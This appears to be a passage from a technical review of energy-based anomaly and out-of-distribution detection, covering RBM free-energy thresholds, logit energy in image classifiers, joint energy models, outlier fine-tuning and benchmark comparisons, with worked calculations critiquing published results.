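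Sekimoto, Takahashi and Yasuda (2024) estimate the score's average and variance as well as its minimum in a related paper, *Quasi-free energy evaluation of Gaussian-Bernoulli restricted Boltzmann machine for anomaly detection*. A user could then express a score as a number of standard deviations above the average, but would still need the shape of the scores' distribution to know the false-alarm rate.

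Sekimoto and Yasuda set the threshold at a probability of 0.9 and measured the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between true and predicted labels. An MCC of 1 means perfect classification, and 0 means the result is no better than guessing. The last column gives the highest MCC any threshold could achieve on the same test images.

| Normal class | Normal and anomalous test images | MCC at chosen threshold | Best MCC |
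|---|---|---|---|
| Three simple patterns with noise | 6,000 and 6,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Digit 6 | 1,000 and 9,000 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Coats | 1,000 and 9,000 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

They conclude that the threshold is reasonable, but the first row casts doubt on this. The best MCC of 1.00 means some threshold separates the two classes almost perfectly. A threshold that caught every anomaly and flagged the intended 10% of normal images would have an MCC of 0.90. The MCC of 0.70 at their threshold means the detector either flagged about 34% of normal images or missed about 34% of anomalies. It could flag that many normal images if test images had higher free energies than training images, which is the reason to set the threshold using held-out scores.

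For coats, the chosen threshold performs almost as well as the best one only because no threshold works well. If it flagged 10% of normal images, an MCC of 0.21 would mean it caught fewer than half of the anomalies.

The digit result also depends on the test set, where 90% of the images are anomalous. If the detector flags 10% of normal images, an MCC of 0.65 means it catches about 91% of anomalies. If only one image in 1,000 were anomalous, the same detector would have an MCC of about 0.09, and fewer than 1% of the images it flagged would be anomalies.

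The search for the minimum probably has little effect on the threshold. If the minimum lies far below the scores of real data, the fitted curve has almost no probability there. A user with several thousand held-out scores can sort them to set the threshold, although a smooth curve may help when there are few scores.

### Scores collected over a window

A monitoring system can also compare the whole distribution of free energies in a recent window with the distribution in normal operation. Liu and colleagues did this for the simulated network of components described earlier, using a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the difference. In a second simulation, they trained one RBM on three normal operating modes. The distances from the training distribution were 0.002 to 0.068 for new data from the normal modes and 0.906 to 6.067 for five faults.

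They treated the free energies in a window as Gaussian. If two Gaussians have the same spread, this distance is the square of the shift between them in standard deviations, so 0.906 corresponds to a shift of 0.95. After such a shift, a threshold with 1% false alarms would catch only about 8% of individual inputs. But the average of 50 independent scores would be 6.7 standard errors above its usual value, which is easy to detect. Comparing distributions also picks up unusually low scores, which an upper threshold ignores.

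Liu and colleagues also tested the method on five months of data from the underfloor heating of a house in Iowa. The distance peaked during two periods of faulty readings, one of which was intermittent and affected only three of the nine sensors. They left measuring false alarms and missed faults to later work.

Scores may shift because normal conditions have drifted, not because of a fault. Counting how often normal operation crosses the threshold can reveal this drift. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) does this with a score based on sudden rises in reconstruction error, and the same count works for free energy. With readings every ten seconds, its threshold should produce about eight false alarms a day. If the count climbs to 30 a day and stays there, the model or the threshold probably needs updating.

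### Early results on mixed records

Do and colleagues tested their mixed-data RBM on seven datasets with about 10% outliers. They reported the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of anomalies caught.

| Dataset | Mixed-data RBM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections (KDD99) | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Australian credit | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| German credit | 0.95 | 0.93 |
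| Heart disease | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Thoracic surgery | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Car fuel consumption | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contraceptive choice | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The RBM did best on four datasets and tied on one. The network dataset is the most useful evidence because its outliers were recorded intrusions. The AUROC on that dataset was 0.914.

In the other six datasets, the researchers created outliers by altering normal records, moving numerical values by two to three standard deviations and changing categorical values. Moving a standardised value this far raises its quadratic term by 2 to 4.5 nats on average, so several such changes in one record are easy for any distance-based method to detect. The test sets were also small. The one for heart disease had 89 records, of which only about nine would have been outliers.

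The RBMs had only two hidden units for the network data and five for the other datasets. Do and colleagues warn that a large model trained on unlabelled data can learn the outliers as if they were normal, so they recommend limiting the number of hidden units or stopping training early.

In their longer paper, Do and colleagues also tested an ordinary RBM on records with a single type of data. They then trained a second RBM on the output of a first one and combined the anomaly rankings from the two levels. The last column below gives the AUROC with both levels weighted equally.

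| Anomalies to detect | Best simple method | Single RBM | Two levels combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other digits among images of 8 | 0.839 | 0.789 | 0.880 |
| Injected anomalies in internet advertisement data | 0.725 | 0.712 | 0.827 |
| Births before 37 weeks | 0.646 | 0.648 | 0.645 |
| Births before 34 weeks | 0.676 | 0.677 | 0.748 |

The simple methods were nearest neighbours, principal component analysis, a Gaussian mixture and a one-class support vector machine. On the digits, the single RBM did worse than all four. Combining two levels helped in three of the four tests, but adding a third level lowered the AUROC on digits to 0.814. Without labelled anomalies, a user would have no direct way to know how many levels to combine.

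### Energy compared with reconstruction error

In *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2016) compared energy with reconstruction error, the score that autoencoders use. For tabular data, their energy was

E(x) = |x − b|² / 2 − (sum of the outputs of a neural network's last layer)

With a single softplus layer, this is the free energy of a Gaussian RBM with σ = 1, so the model keeps the quadratic term. They trained it by denoising score matching, which gives the model a natural way to reconstruct an input by moving it downhill in energy:

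reconstruction of x = x − ∇E(x)

The squared reconstruction error is therefore |∇E(x)|², the squared steepness of the energy surface at x. Normal inputs should lie near the bottom of a valley, where energy and steepness are both low. But the surface is also flat at the top of a hill, where an anomaly can have high energy and no reconstruction error.

Suppose normal readings form two equally common Gaussian clusters at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the energy relative to the cluster centres.

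| Reading | Energy | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 3.8 | 0 |

The reading of 0 is the rarest of the three and lies at an energy peak between the clusters, but its reconstruction error is as low as a cluster centre's. Zhai and colleagues argue that anomalies seldom lie near such a peak when the data have many dimensions.

Reconstruction error depends only on the slope of the energy, so the wrong offsets that score matching can leave between clusters do not affect it. The paper does not discuss this advantage.

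In the experiments, energy gave the higher F-score on eight of nine datasets, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points. The table shows the three tabular datasets.

| Dataset | Energy | Reconstruction error | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | 0.740 | 0.733 | 0.735 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.838 | 0.839 | 0.848 |
| Usenet messages | 0.748 | 0.731 | 0.740 |

These gaps are small, and the tables give no measure of variation between runs, so the consistency across datasets is better evidence for energy than any single gap. Zhai and colleagues suggest that other methods did better on the thyroid data because those records have only ten dimensions, few enough for kernel-based methods to work well.

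On KDD99, the energy detector had a precision of 86% and a recall of 64%. If 20% of the test records were outliers, the ratio listed for this dataset, the false-alarm rate was about 2.6%. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 2% of its alarms would be real if one record in 1,000 were an anomaly.

### Nine detectors on bank and network records

Niimi compared a deep Boltzmann machine with eight other detectors on two larger datasets. Each detector was trained on normal records, using 20 random seeds. The Boltzmann machine's score was the mean-field energy without the entropy term.

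The first dataset has 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank. The 11.7% who agreed to open a term deposit count as the anomalies, but nothing makes their records inherently strange, so a density model may have little to detect. The second, NSL-KDD, is a cleaned version of the KDD99 network data. Niimi kept normal connections and denial-of-service attacks, and reduced the attacks to 10% of the records.

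| Detector | Bank AUROC | Bank AUC-PR | Network AUROC | Network AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Boltzmann machine | 0.713 | 0.275 | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.275 | 0.993 | 0.960 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.685 | 0.252 | 0.984 | 0.881 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.659 | 0.205 | 0.767 | 0.266 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.650 | 0.247 | 0.940 | 0.590 |
| COPOD | 0.637 | 0.189 | 0.963 | 0.741 |
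| ECOD | 0.637 | 0.189 | 0.970 | 0.783 |
| Isolation forest | 0.617 | 0.164 | 0.964 | 0.702 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.607 | 0.178 | 0.983 | 0.960 |

The difference between the Boltzmann machine and the autoencoder on the bank data could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). On the network data, the Boltzmann machine's lead was small but consistent across seeds.

Neither detector would be much use to the bank. With the best possible threshold, the Boltzmann machine's F-score was 0.339, while flagging every customer would give 0.21. On the network data, its best F-score was 0.943. If precision and recall were equal at that threshold, the false-alarm rate was about 0.6%. At that rate, if one in 1,000 connections were an attack, about 13% of alarms would be real.

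Some details of the test favour the neural networks. Niimi scored the full datasets, including the records used for training. The Boltzmann machine and the three neural detectors had trained on about 90% of the normal records, while the other five detectors had trained on only 8,000 records. Niimi also chose the size of the Boltzmann machine by its AUROC on the bank data, using labels that a real user would not have.

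A single RBM with 48 hidden units did just as well. Over 20 seeds, its AUROC was 0.721 on the bank data and 0.995 on the network data. Its results on the bank data also varied much less between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.013 compared with 0.041 for the deep model. One unlucky training run of the deep model could therefore matter more than the choice between it and the autoencoder. These tests give little reason to prefer the deep model, whose exact free energy is also impractical to compute.

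### Combining energy with an autoencoder

Niimi expected the two scores to complement each other, because the energy depends on hidden units that respond to the whole record, while the autoencoder adds up its errors column by column. Niimi combined the scores by converting each to a percentile rank and averaging the ranks. For example, a record at the 99th percentile for energy and the 61st for reconstruction error gets a combined score of 80.

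The rank average raised the AUROC on the bank data from 0.731 for the autoencoder alone to 0.745 (p = 0.008). On the network data, the AUROC rose from 0.9933 to 0.9953. A weighted average of the standardised scores did slightly worse than the rank average on both datasets, even though it used labelled data from the other seeds to set the weights.

Averaging the autoencoder's ranks with those of any of the other seven detectors lowered the AUROC on both datasets. On the bank data, the drop ranged from 0.013 with the variational autoencoder to 0.044 with the one-class support vector machine. Niimi concludes that the Boltzmann machine provides information that the other detectors do not.

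The improvement holds on these datasets, but the explanation needs a stronger test. The Boltzmann machine was also the most accurate of the possible partners, and giving a weak detector half the weight often makes a combination worse. Niimi could have tuned the weight for every partner. Averaging two autoencoders trained with different seeds would also have shown how much of the gain comes from averaging out random variation.

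The combined score needs its own threshold. An average percentile rank above 95 would occur in 0.5% of normal records if the two ranks were independent, and in 5% if they were identical. The threshold should therefore be a quantile of the combined scores of held-out normal records.

### What the entropy term changed

Niimi left out the entropy because subtracting it narrowed the gap between the scores of anomalies and normal inputs in the bank data. The entropy averaged 0.43 nats higher for anomalies because their hidden units were less certain to be on or off.

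Leaving out the entropy barely changed detection. On the bank data, it raised the deep model's AUROC from 0.711 to 0.713 (p = 0.055) and its AUC-PR from 0.271 to 0.275. The single RBM did not improve, with an AUROC of 0.721 without the entropy and 0.722 with it. On the network data, both models gained only 0.0003. A user without labelled anomalies has little reason to expect that dropping the term will help.

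### Tracing an alarm to its columns

A person who investigates an alarm needs to know which values caused it. Niimi replaced the values in a record one column at a time with the column's most common normal value and measured the change in energy. Replacing two values together can change the energy by more or less than the sum of the two separate changes.

The two-bit RBM from earlier shows why. The input (1, 1) has a free energy of −0.018. Changing either bit to 0 creates a mismatch and raises the free energy by 1.325. Changing both gives (0, 0), which has the same free energy as (1, 1), so the joint change is 0. The interaction is the joint change minus the two separate changes, or 0 − 1.325 − 1.325 = −2.65.

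On the bank data, the average interaction differed clearly between anomalies and normal records for 31 of 91 column pairs, after correction for multiple tests. The largest difference was for job and education. These interactions can help explain a score, but they are weaker as detectors, with an AUROC of at most 0.71 for the best single pair.

### Binned inputs and training time

Niimi's Boltzmann machine accepts only binary inputs, so Niimi divided each numerical column into about five bins with similar numbers of records. A value far above anything in the training data falls into the top bin, along with roughly a fifth of normal records. Binning can therefore hide a broken sensor, as the rank transformation for Gaussian RBMs can. All nine detectors received the binned data, which may have put COPOD and ECOD at a particular disadvantage because they look for values in the tails of each column.

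Two datasets are too few to show how the method would perform elsewhere, and the comparison leaves out recent detectors based on diffusion models and transformers. The deep Boltzmann machine took 176 seconds to train on the bank data and 468 seconds on the network data, about 11 and 17 times as long as the autoencoder. Scoring is much faster, and adding the energy to an existing autoencoder increased the scoring time on the bank data by about a third.

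## Using a classifier's outputs as a free energy

Many recent OOD detectors for images start from the logit energy, the free energy computed from an ordinary classifier's outputs.

### From logits to energy

A classifier with K classes computes K logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x) and converts them to class probabilities with the softmax function:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

In their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues treat −f_y(x) as the energy of input x paired with label y. With T = 1, the logit energy is then

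E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

They tried temperatures up to 1,000 and found that FPR95 rose with T, so they recommend T = 1.

The sum has K positive terms, the largest of which is exp(f_max), where f_max is the largest logit. The logit energy therefore lies between −f_max − log K and −f_max. With ten classes, it is at most 2.3 below −f_max, so the score mostly reflects the largest logit.

The older baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence in its top class. The two scores are related by

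log max_y p(y | x) = f_max(x) + E(x)

Adding f_max removes the overall level of the logits, so confidence depends only on the differences between them. The logits (8, 0, 0) and (18, 10, 10) both give a confidence of 0.999, but their energies are −8.00 and −18.00. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

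### The CIFAR-10 results of 2020

Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using six sets of OOD images.

| OOD images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN (scenes) | 56.0% | 33.7% | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 59.5% | 40.1% | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
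| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.5% | 35.6% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 30.8% | 8.3% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 52.2% | 27.6% | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Average | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

The average FPR95 fell by 18 percentage points, but the average AUROC rose by only 0.01. On SVHN and Textures, FPR95 improved while AUROC got worse. This can happen because FPR95 describes a single threshold, while AUROC covers all of them. The energy score let through fewer SVHN house numbers at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, but more at some stricter thresholds. A group of house numbers with very low energies would cause this.

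With a network trained on CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues report the reverse pattern on SVHN. FPR95 worsened slightly, from 84.6% to 85.8%, while AUROC improved from 0.714 to 0.740. Across all six OOD sets, the average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, but a detector with that error rate would still be very weak.

### Does the score follow input density?

Liu and colleagues describe their scores as "provably aligned with the density of inputs", and the claim is still in use. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) gives almost the same reason for using the score.

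Classification training cannot establish this. Suppose a network adds the same amount c(x) to all the logits of an input x, where c can be any function. The class probabilities stay the same because the extra factor cancels:

exp(f_y + c) / Σ_k exp(f_k + c) = exp(f_y) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

The predictions and the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers, therefore don't change, but the energy becomes E(x) − c(x). For any density q(x), choosing c(x) = E(x) + log q(x) makes the new energy −log q(x), so a perfect classifier's energy can correspond to any density.

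For example, suppose a network gives a typical photograph the logits (8, 0, 0) and a noise image the logits (5, 0, 0). Their energies are −8.00 and −5.01, so the noise looks less normal. Now suppose a second network gives the photograph the same logits but adds 10 to each of the noise image's logits. It assigns each image the same class probabilities as the first network did, but the noise now has an energy of −15.01 and looks far more normal than the photograph.

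In real networks, training constrains c(x). For a training image with label y, a gradient step on the logits raises the correct one in proportion to 1 − p(y | x) and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability. These changes add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never alters the sum of the last layer's weight vectors. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. The average logit then becomes almost the same for every input, and the energy depends on how far the largest logits are above that average.

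This suggests why the score often works without measuring density. An image with strong features of a known class gets a large logit, and many unfamiliar images lack such features. The score reflects evidence for the known classes, not how common an input is. If one class has 100 times as many training images as another and both are equally varied, an energy that measured density would be lower for the common class by log 100, or about 4.6. A classifier can separate the classes perfectly without reproducing that difference.

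Liu and colleagues argue that classification training lowers the energy of training images. It usually does, because it widens the gap between the correct logit and the others. But maximum likelihood training also raises the energy of samples drawn from the model, and classification training has no equivalent step for inputs outside the training set.

Yixuan Li, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later worked on a score with a firmer link to density. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) point out that a classifier normally has no explicit estimate of likelihood. They scale each feature vector to length 1 and assume that the vectors of each class follow a particular bell-shaped distribution on the sphere. Under that assumption, the log-sum-exp of the outputs equals the log-density of the features plus a constant. The result holds only if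 the features follow that distribution, and it doesn't give the density of the images themselves.

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, address the narrower problem that some classes tend to get larger logits than others, whatever the image. They subtract each class's average logit over validation images before computing the energy. This removes fixed differences between classes but not a shift c(x) that varies from one input to the next.

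### Joint energy models

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had already noticed that the free shift in the logits could carry a density. Their joint energy model (JEM) is an ordinary classifier network trained to maximise

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term is the usual classification objective. The second lowers the logit energy of training images and raises it for images sampled from the model. In the example above, adding 10 to the logits of noise images would now increase Z and reduce the likelihood of the training images, so training would correct this change.

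JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of the difference came from removing batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training. The standard network reached 93.6% without it.

The table compares AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The logit energy results are from Liu et al., and the others are from Grathwohl et al.

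| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, maximum softmax | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, maximum softmax | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary classifier, logit energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

JEM's density score detected out-of-distribution images less well than JEM's softmax confidence did, and less well than the logit energy of a classifier that was never trained as a density model. This suggests that logit energy doesn't work by approximating density, because if it did, training the density directly should have helped.

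One weakness of this evidence is that JEM may not have learned the density accurately. Its sampling chains took only 20 steps per update, with a step size at least 10,000 times too large for the amount of noise. Kim and Ye's experiments showed that such chains can leave large errors in the energy. Labels may also affect what an energy model learns, and Grathwohl and colleagues suggest them as one reason JEM outperformed an earlier energy model.

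JEMs are also hard to train. Training regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart it with lower learning rates or stronger regularisation. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) attributes the instability to poor samples, which unbalance the contributions of real and sampled inputs to each update, and proposes a procedure that restores the balance. Researchers still use JEMs, for instance in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

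### Fine-tuning with outliers

Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler way to control the energy. They fine-tune the classifier on its original training images together with a large collection of unrelated ones, and add a penalty to the classification loss:

λ · [mean of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²]

The first mean penalizes training images with energy above the margin m_in, and the second penalizes outliers with energy below m_out. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.1, m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. A training image with an energy of −20 then contributes 3² = 9 to the first mean, and an outlier with an energy of −7 contributes 2² = 4 to the second.

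The supplement gives the correct margins for reimplementing the method, but the main text swaps the candidate values for m_in and m_out. With the margins swapped, the penalty would apply only to training images with energies above −5 and outliers with energies below −23, so most images would have no effect on the energy.

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of web images, with the CIFAR images removed. Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor. Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, used the same outliers but trained the classifier to assign every class equal probability on them.

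| Training data and method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, logit energy | 33.0% | 0.919 | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | 8.5% | 0.983 | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning | 3.3% | 0.989 | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, logit energy | 73.6% | 0.796 | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure | 58.1% | 0.852 | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning | 47.6% | 0.885 | 24.6% |

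Fine-tuning greatly improved detection with almost no loss of accuracy, although Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once. The benefit varied between OOD sets. For the CIFAR-100 model, FPR95 fell from 85.8% to 29.0% on house numbers, but only from 79.5% to 64.8% on resized LSUN scenes.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that this training is equivalent to training a binary classifier to distinguish the original data from the outliers. A short calculation shows why. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of the two sets at x. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives the best energy:

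E*(x) = m_in + (m_out − m_in) · p_out(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

With the CIFAR-10 margins, an input where both sets are equally dense gets an energy of −14. The network can use the free shift c(x) to reach this energy while keeping the best possible class probabilities, so in principle the two parts of the loss don't conflict.

The fine-tuned energy therefore depends on the ratio of an input's density in the normal data to its density among the outliers. An input that is extremely rare in the normal data still gets an energy of about −22.8, close to the most normal value, if it is 100 times rarer among the outliers. Where neither set has examples, the penalty does not constrain the energy. The method works best if the outliers resemble the anomalies the detector will be given.

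### Ambiguous inputs

Without fine-tuning, the logit energy can treat an ambiguous input as more normal than a clear one.

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0) | 0.999 | −8.00 |
| (8, 8, 0) | 0.50 | −8.69 |

The second input could belong to either of two classes, but its energy is lower than the first input's by log 2 because both large logits contribute to the sum. Softmax confidence would flag it.

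Many weak matches can also add up to a low energy. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes assigns an image a logit of 5 for each of 20 dog breeds and 0 for every other class. The image's energy is −8.28. An image with one logit of 8 and the rest at 0 has almost the same energy, −8.29. The largest softmax probability is 0.04 for the first image and 0.75 for the second.

Whether this is an error depends on what the detector is for. A photograph of a known breed that looks like another is in-distribution, so an OOD detector should accept it. But the classifier may well mislabel it, so energy is a poor warning of mistakes in such cases. If the photograph shows an unfamiliar animal that resembles several known breeds, accepting it means missing an OOD input.

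### Inputs far from the training data

Unlike the free energy of a Gaussian RBM, the logit energy has no quadratic term to penalise extreme inputs. For many networks, it falls without limit as inputs move away from the data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each one. If an input x is scaled up to tx, it eventually stays in one region for all larger t. From then on, every logit is a straight line in t:

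f_k(tx) = s_k t + a_k

The class with the steepest slope ends up with the largest logit. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a very mild condition, its softmax probability approaches 1 as the input moves farther out in almost any direction.

Their theorem concerns confidence, but the same formula determines the energy. The energy falls towards minus infinity if any slope is positive, and rises if all the slopes are negative. Weight decay makes the second case unlikely because it keeps the average logit nearly constant. The slopes then add up to about zero, so at least one must be positive unless they are all zero.

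Suppose a classifier of sensor readings has the logits (x, −x, 0) and its training readings lie between −5 and 5. A reading of 5 has an energy of −5.01. If the sensor breaks and reports 500, the energy is −500, so the reading scores as extremely normal. In a Gaussian RBM with σ = 1 and a visible bias of 0, the quadratic term alone would add 125,000 to the free energy of that reading. The classifier's energy doesn't define a density over all real-valued readings, because exp(−E(x)) grows as x moves away from 0 and Z is infinite.

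Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have fixed limits. Some networks, including many transformers, also rescale their features to a fixed size just before the last layer, which keeps the logits bounded. The problem is most serious for unbounded measurements, though a simple range check would catch the worst cases.

Hein and colleagues reduced overconfidence by training the classifier to give equal class probabilities to noise images, including versions altered to make it as confident as possible. This training doesn't necessarily give those images a high energy. If all ten logits of a noise image equal 10, the class probabilities are equal, but the energy is −12.3. The same problem can occur when Outlier Exposure is combined with an energy score.

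### Changes that the last layer ignores

The last layer of a classifier usually computes the logits as weighted sums of the network's features. If there are more features than classes, some changes to the features leave every logit the same, and therefore the free energy too. These changes form the null space of the weight matrix. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) shows that the free energy score can miss OOD inputs whose features differ from those of normal inputs in these directions.

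In a classifier with three features and two classes, the logits could be the first two features. The feature vectors (8, 0, 0) and (8, 0, 50) would then both give the logits (8, 0) and an energy of −8.00, even if the third feature never exceeded 1 in training. Softmax confidence and any other score computed only from the logits would also be the same for both vectors. The main CIFAR-10 network in the study has 128 features and 10 classes, so its features can vary in at least 118 independent directions without changing the energy.

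Moving the features in other directions changes the logits very little. In the weakest of these directions, moving them a distance d changes the logits by only d times the smallest non-zero singular value of the weight matrix.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues mainly propose inserting a linear layer that reduces the number of features before the last layer, and adding a penalty of λ divided by the smallest singular value to the training loss. They tested both changes on three methods that train the energy with artificial outliers. VOS and FFS create the outliers as feature vectors, while Dream-OOD generates images. The table shows averages over five OOD sets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet-100, a 100-class collection of larger photographs.

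| Training data and method | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VOS | 33.7% | 28.2% | 0.922 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10, FFS | 34.8% | 31.0% | 0.905 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-100, VOS | 71.0% | 68.6% | 0.810 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100, FFS | 71.9% | 66.1% | 0.809 | 0.835 |
| CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD | 51.0% | 42.8% | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD | 39.3% | 36.5% | 0.918 | 0.927 |

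The improvements are consistent but mostly modest. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because each "after" figure comes from one of the best of many combinations of layer size and penalty.

The explanation is less convincing than the results. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the extra layer cannot shrink the null space in the original feature space, where at least 118 of the 128 directions still have no effect on the logits. The benefit must come from how the extra layer changes training. With VOS, for example, the artificial outliers now lie in the smaller feature space, so less of their difference from normal images falls in directions that don't affect the logits.

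Completely removing the null space of the last layer also gave mixed results. It worked best for Dream-OOD, but reducing the CIFAR-10 VOS model to 10 features raised FPR95 from 33.7% to 37.6%. In the supplement to *FEVER-OOD*, adding the singular value penalty as well gave an average FPR95 of 66.2% and an average classification accuracy of only 58%, and results varied greatly between runs.

A more direct test would take the OOD images that a detector accepts and measure how much of their difference from normal images lies in the null space. A large share would show that null-space directions cause the misses.

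### Near and far OOD images in current benchmarks

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, separates near-OOD images, which resemble the training data but belong to other classes, from far-OOD images such as textures. The CIFAR results below are OpenOOD figures that Xu and Yang list. The ImageNet results come from Burapacheep and Li, who used a standard 1,000-class network and one near-OOD collection.

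| Training data | OOD images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2% | 61.3% | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7% | 41.7% | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8% | 55.6% | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7% | 56.6% | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| ImageNet-1k | Near | 56.9% | 60.6% | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| ImageNet-1k | Far | 51.5% | 38.4% | 0.853 | 0.899 |

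Energy had a higher AUROC than softmax on all three far-OOD tests, with a clear advantage on ImageNet. On near-OOD images, it had a higher FPR95 in every test. This may be partly because an unfamiliar animal can resemble two known classes, which lowers the classifier's confidence but also the image's energy.

On CIFAR-10, energy now has a worse FPR95 than softmax even for far-OOD images, the opposite of the 2020 result. The two comparisons used different networks and some different OOD sets. The energy score's far-OOD FPR95 also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, so a result from a single network can be misleading.

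Changes to training help in some cases. Xu and Yang found that a few weights in the last layer often dominate a prediction, so an OOD image that happens to activate them can get a large logit. Capping each weight's contribution during training raised the energy score's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.876 to 0.916. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, it stayed at 0.825, and the detector still accepted about 60% of near-OOD images.

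Deliberate attacks are harder to detect. Gursoy and Mansard altered images slightly to change the classifier's decision and tested a range of detectors on four ImageNet networks. Several strong detectors did little better than guessing on at least one network, and different detectors failed on different networks. Combining energy with two other scores gave the highest average AUROC on all four.

### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

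*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested the logit energy on a practical classifier, which labels photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The OOD images were cars, textures and flowers. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Logit energy | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Five separate yes-or-no outputs | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
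| Outlier Exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class for OOD images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The table shows almost no difference between softmax and logit energy, although the study calls the gain from switching to logit energy meaningful. Both scores rated flowers as more normal than apple leaves over half the time, and the energy detector accepted 99.6% of flowers at the usual threshold. Elsewhere the study gives the softmax AUROC for flowers as 0.58. Reversing the sign of the score would produce that value, so either it or the table's figure may be wrong.

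Fine-tuning with only 1,600 outlier images improved detection substantially but reduced classification accuracy from 93.4% to 92.3%. The study set the margins to the median energies of normal and outlier validation images. This suits a new network better than copying the original margins, because the scale of the logits varies between networks. The tuned detector still accepted 31% of cars and 21% of flowers as normal.

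The extra class did best, but the study excludes it from the comparison because it needs labelled OOD images. Energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images and also required knowing that they were OOD, so comparing the two seems fair. Fine-tuning amounts to training a classifier to recognise outliers, so an engineer who has suitable outliers should also try training one directly.

The original classifier's features contained much more information about flowers than its logits did. A score based on the distance to the five nearest training images in feature space reached an AUROC of 0.81 without retraining. The network had 512 features and only five logits, so at least 507 feature directions had no effect on its energy.

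## Unusual images that receive low energy

In the apple leaf test, a classifier gave flowers lower energy than leaves over half the time, so the flowers scored as more normal. Even models trained to estimate the density of images have a systematic weakness, often giving lower energy to smooth or simple images than to images like those they were trained on.

### House numbers and blank images

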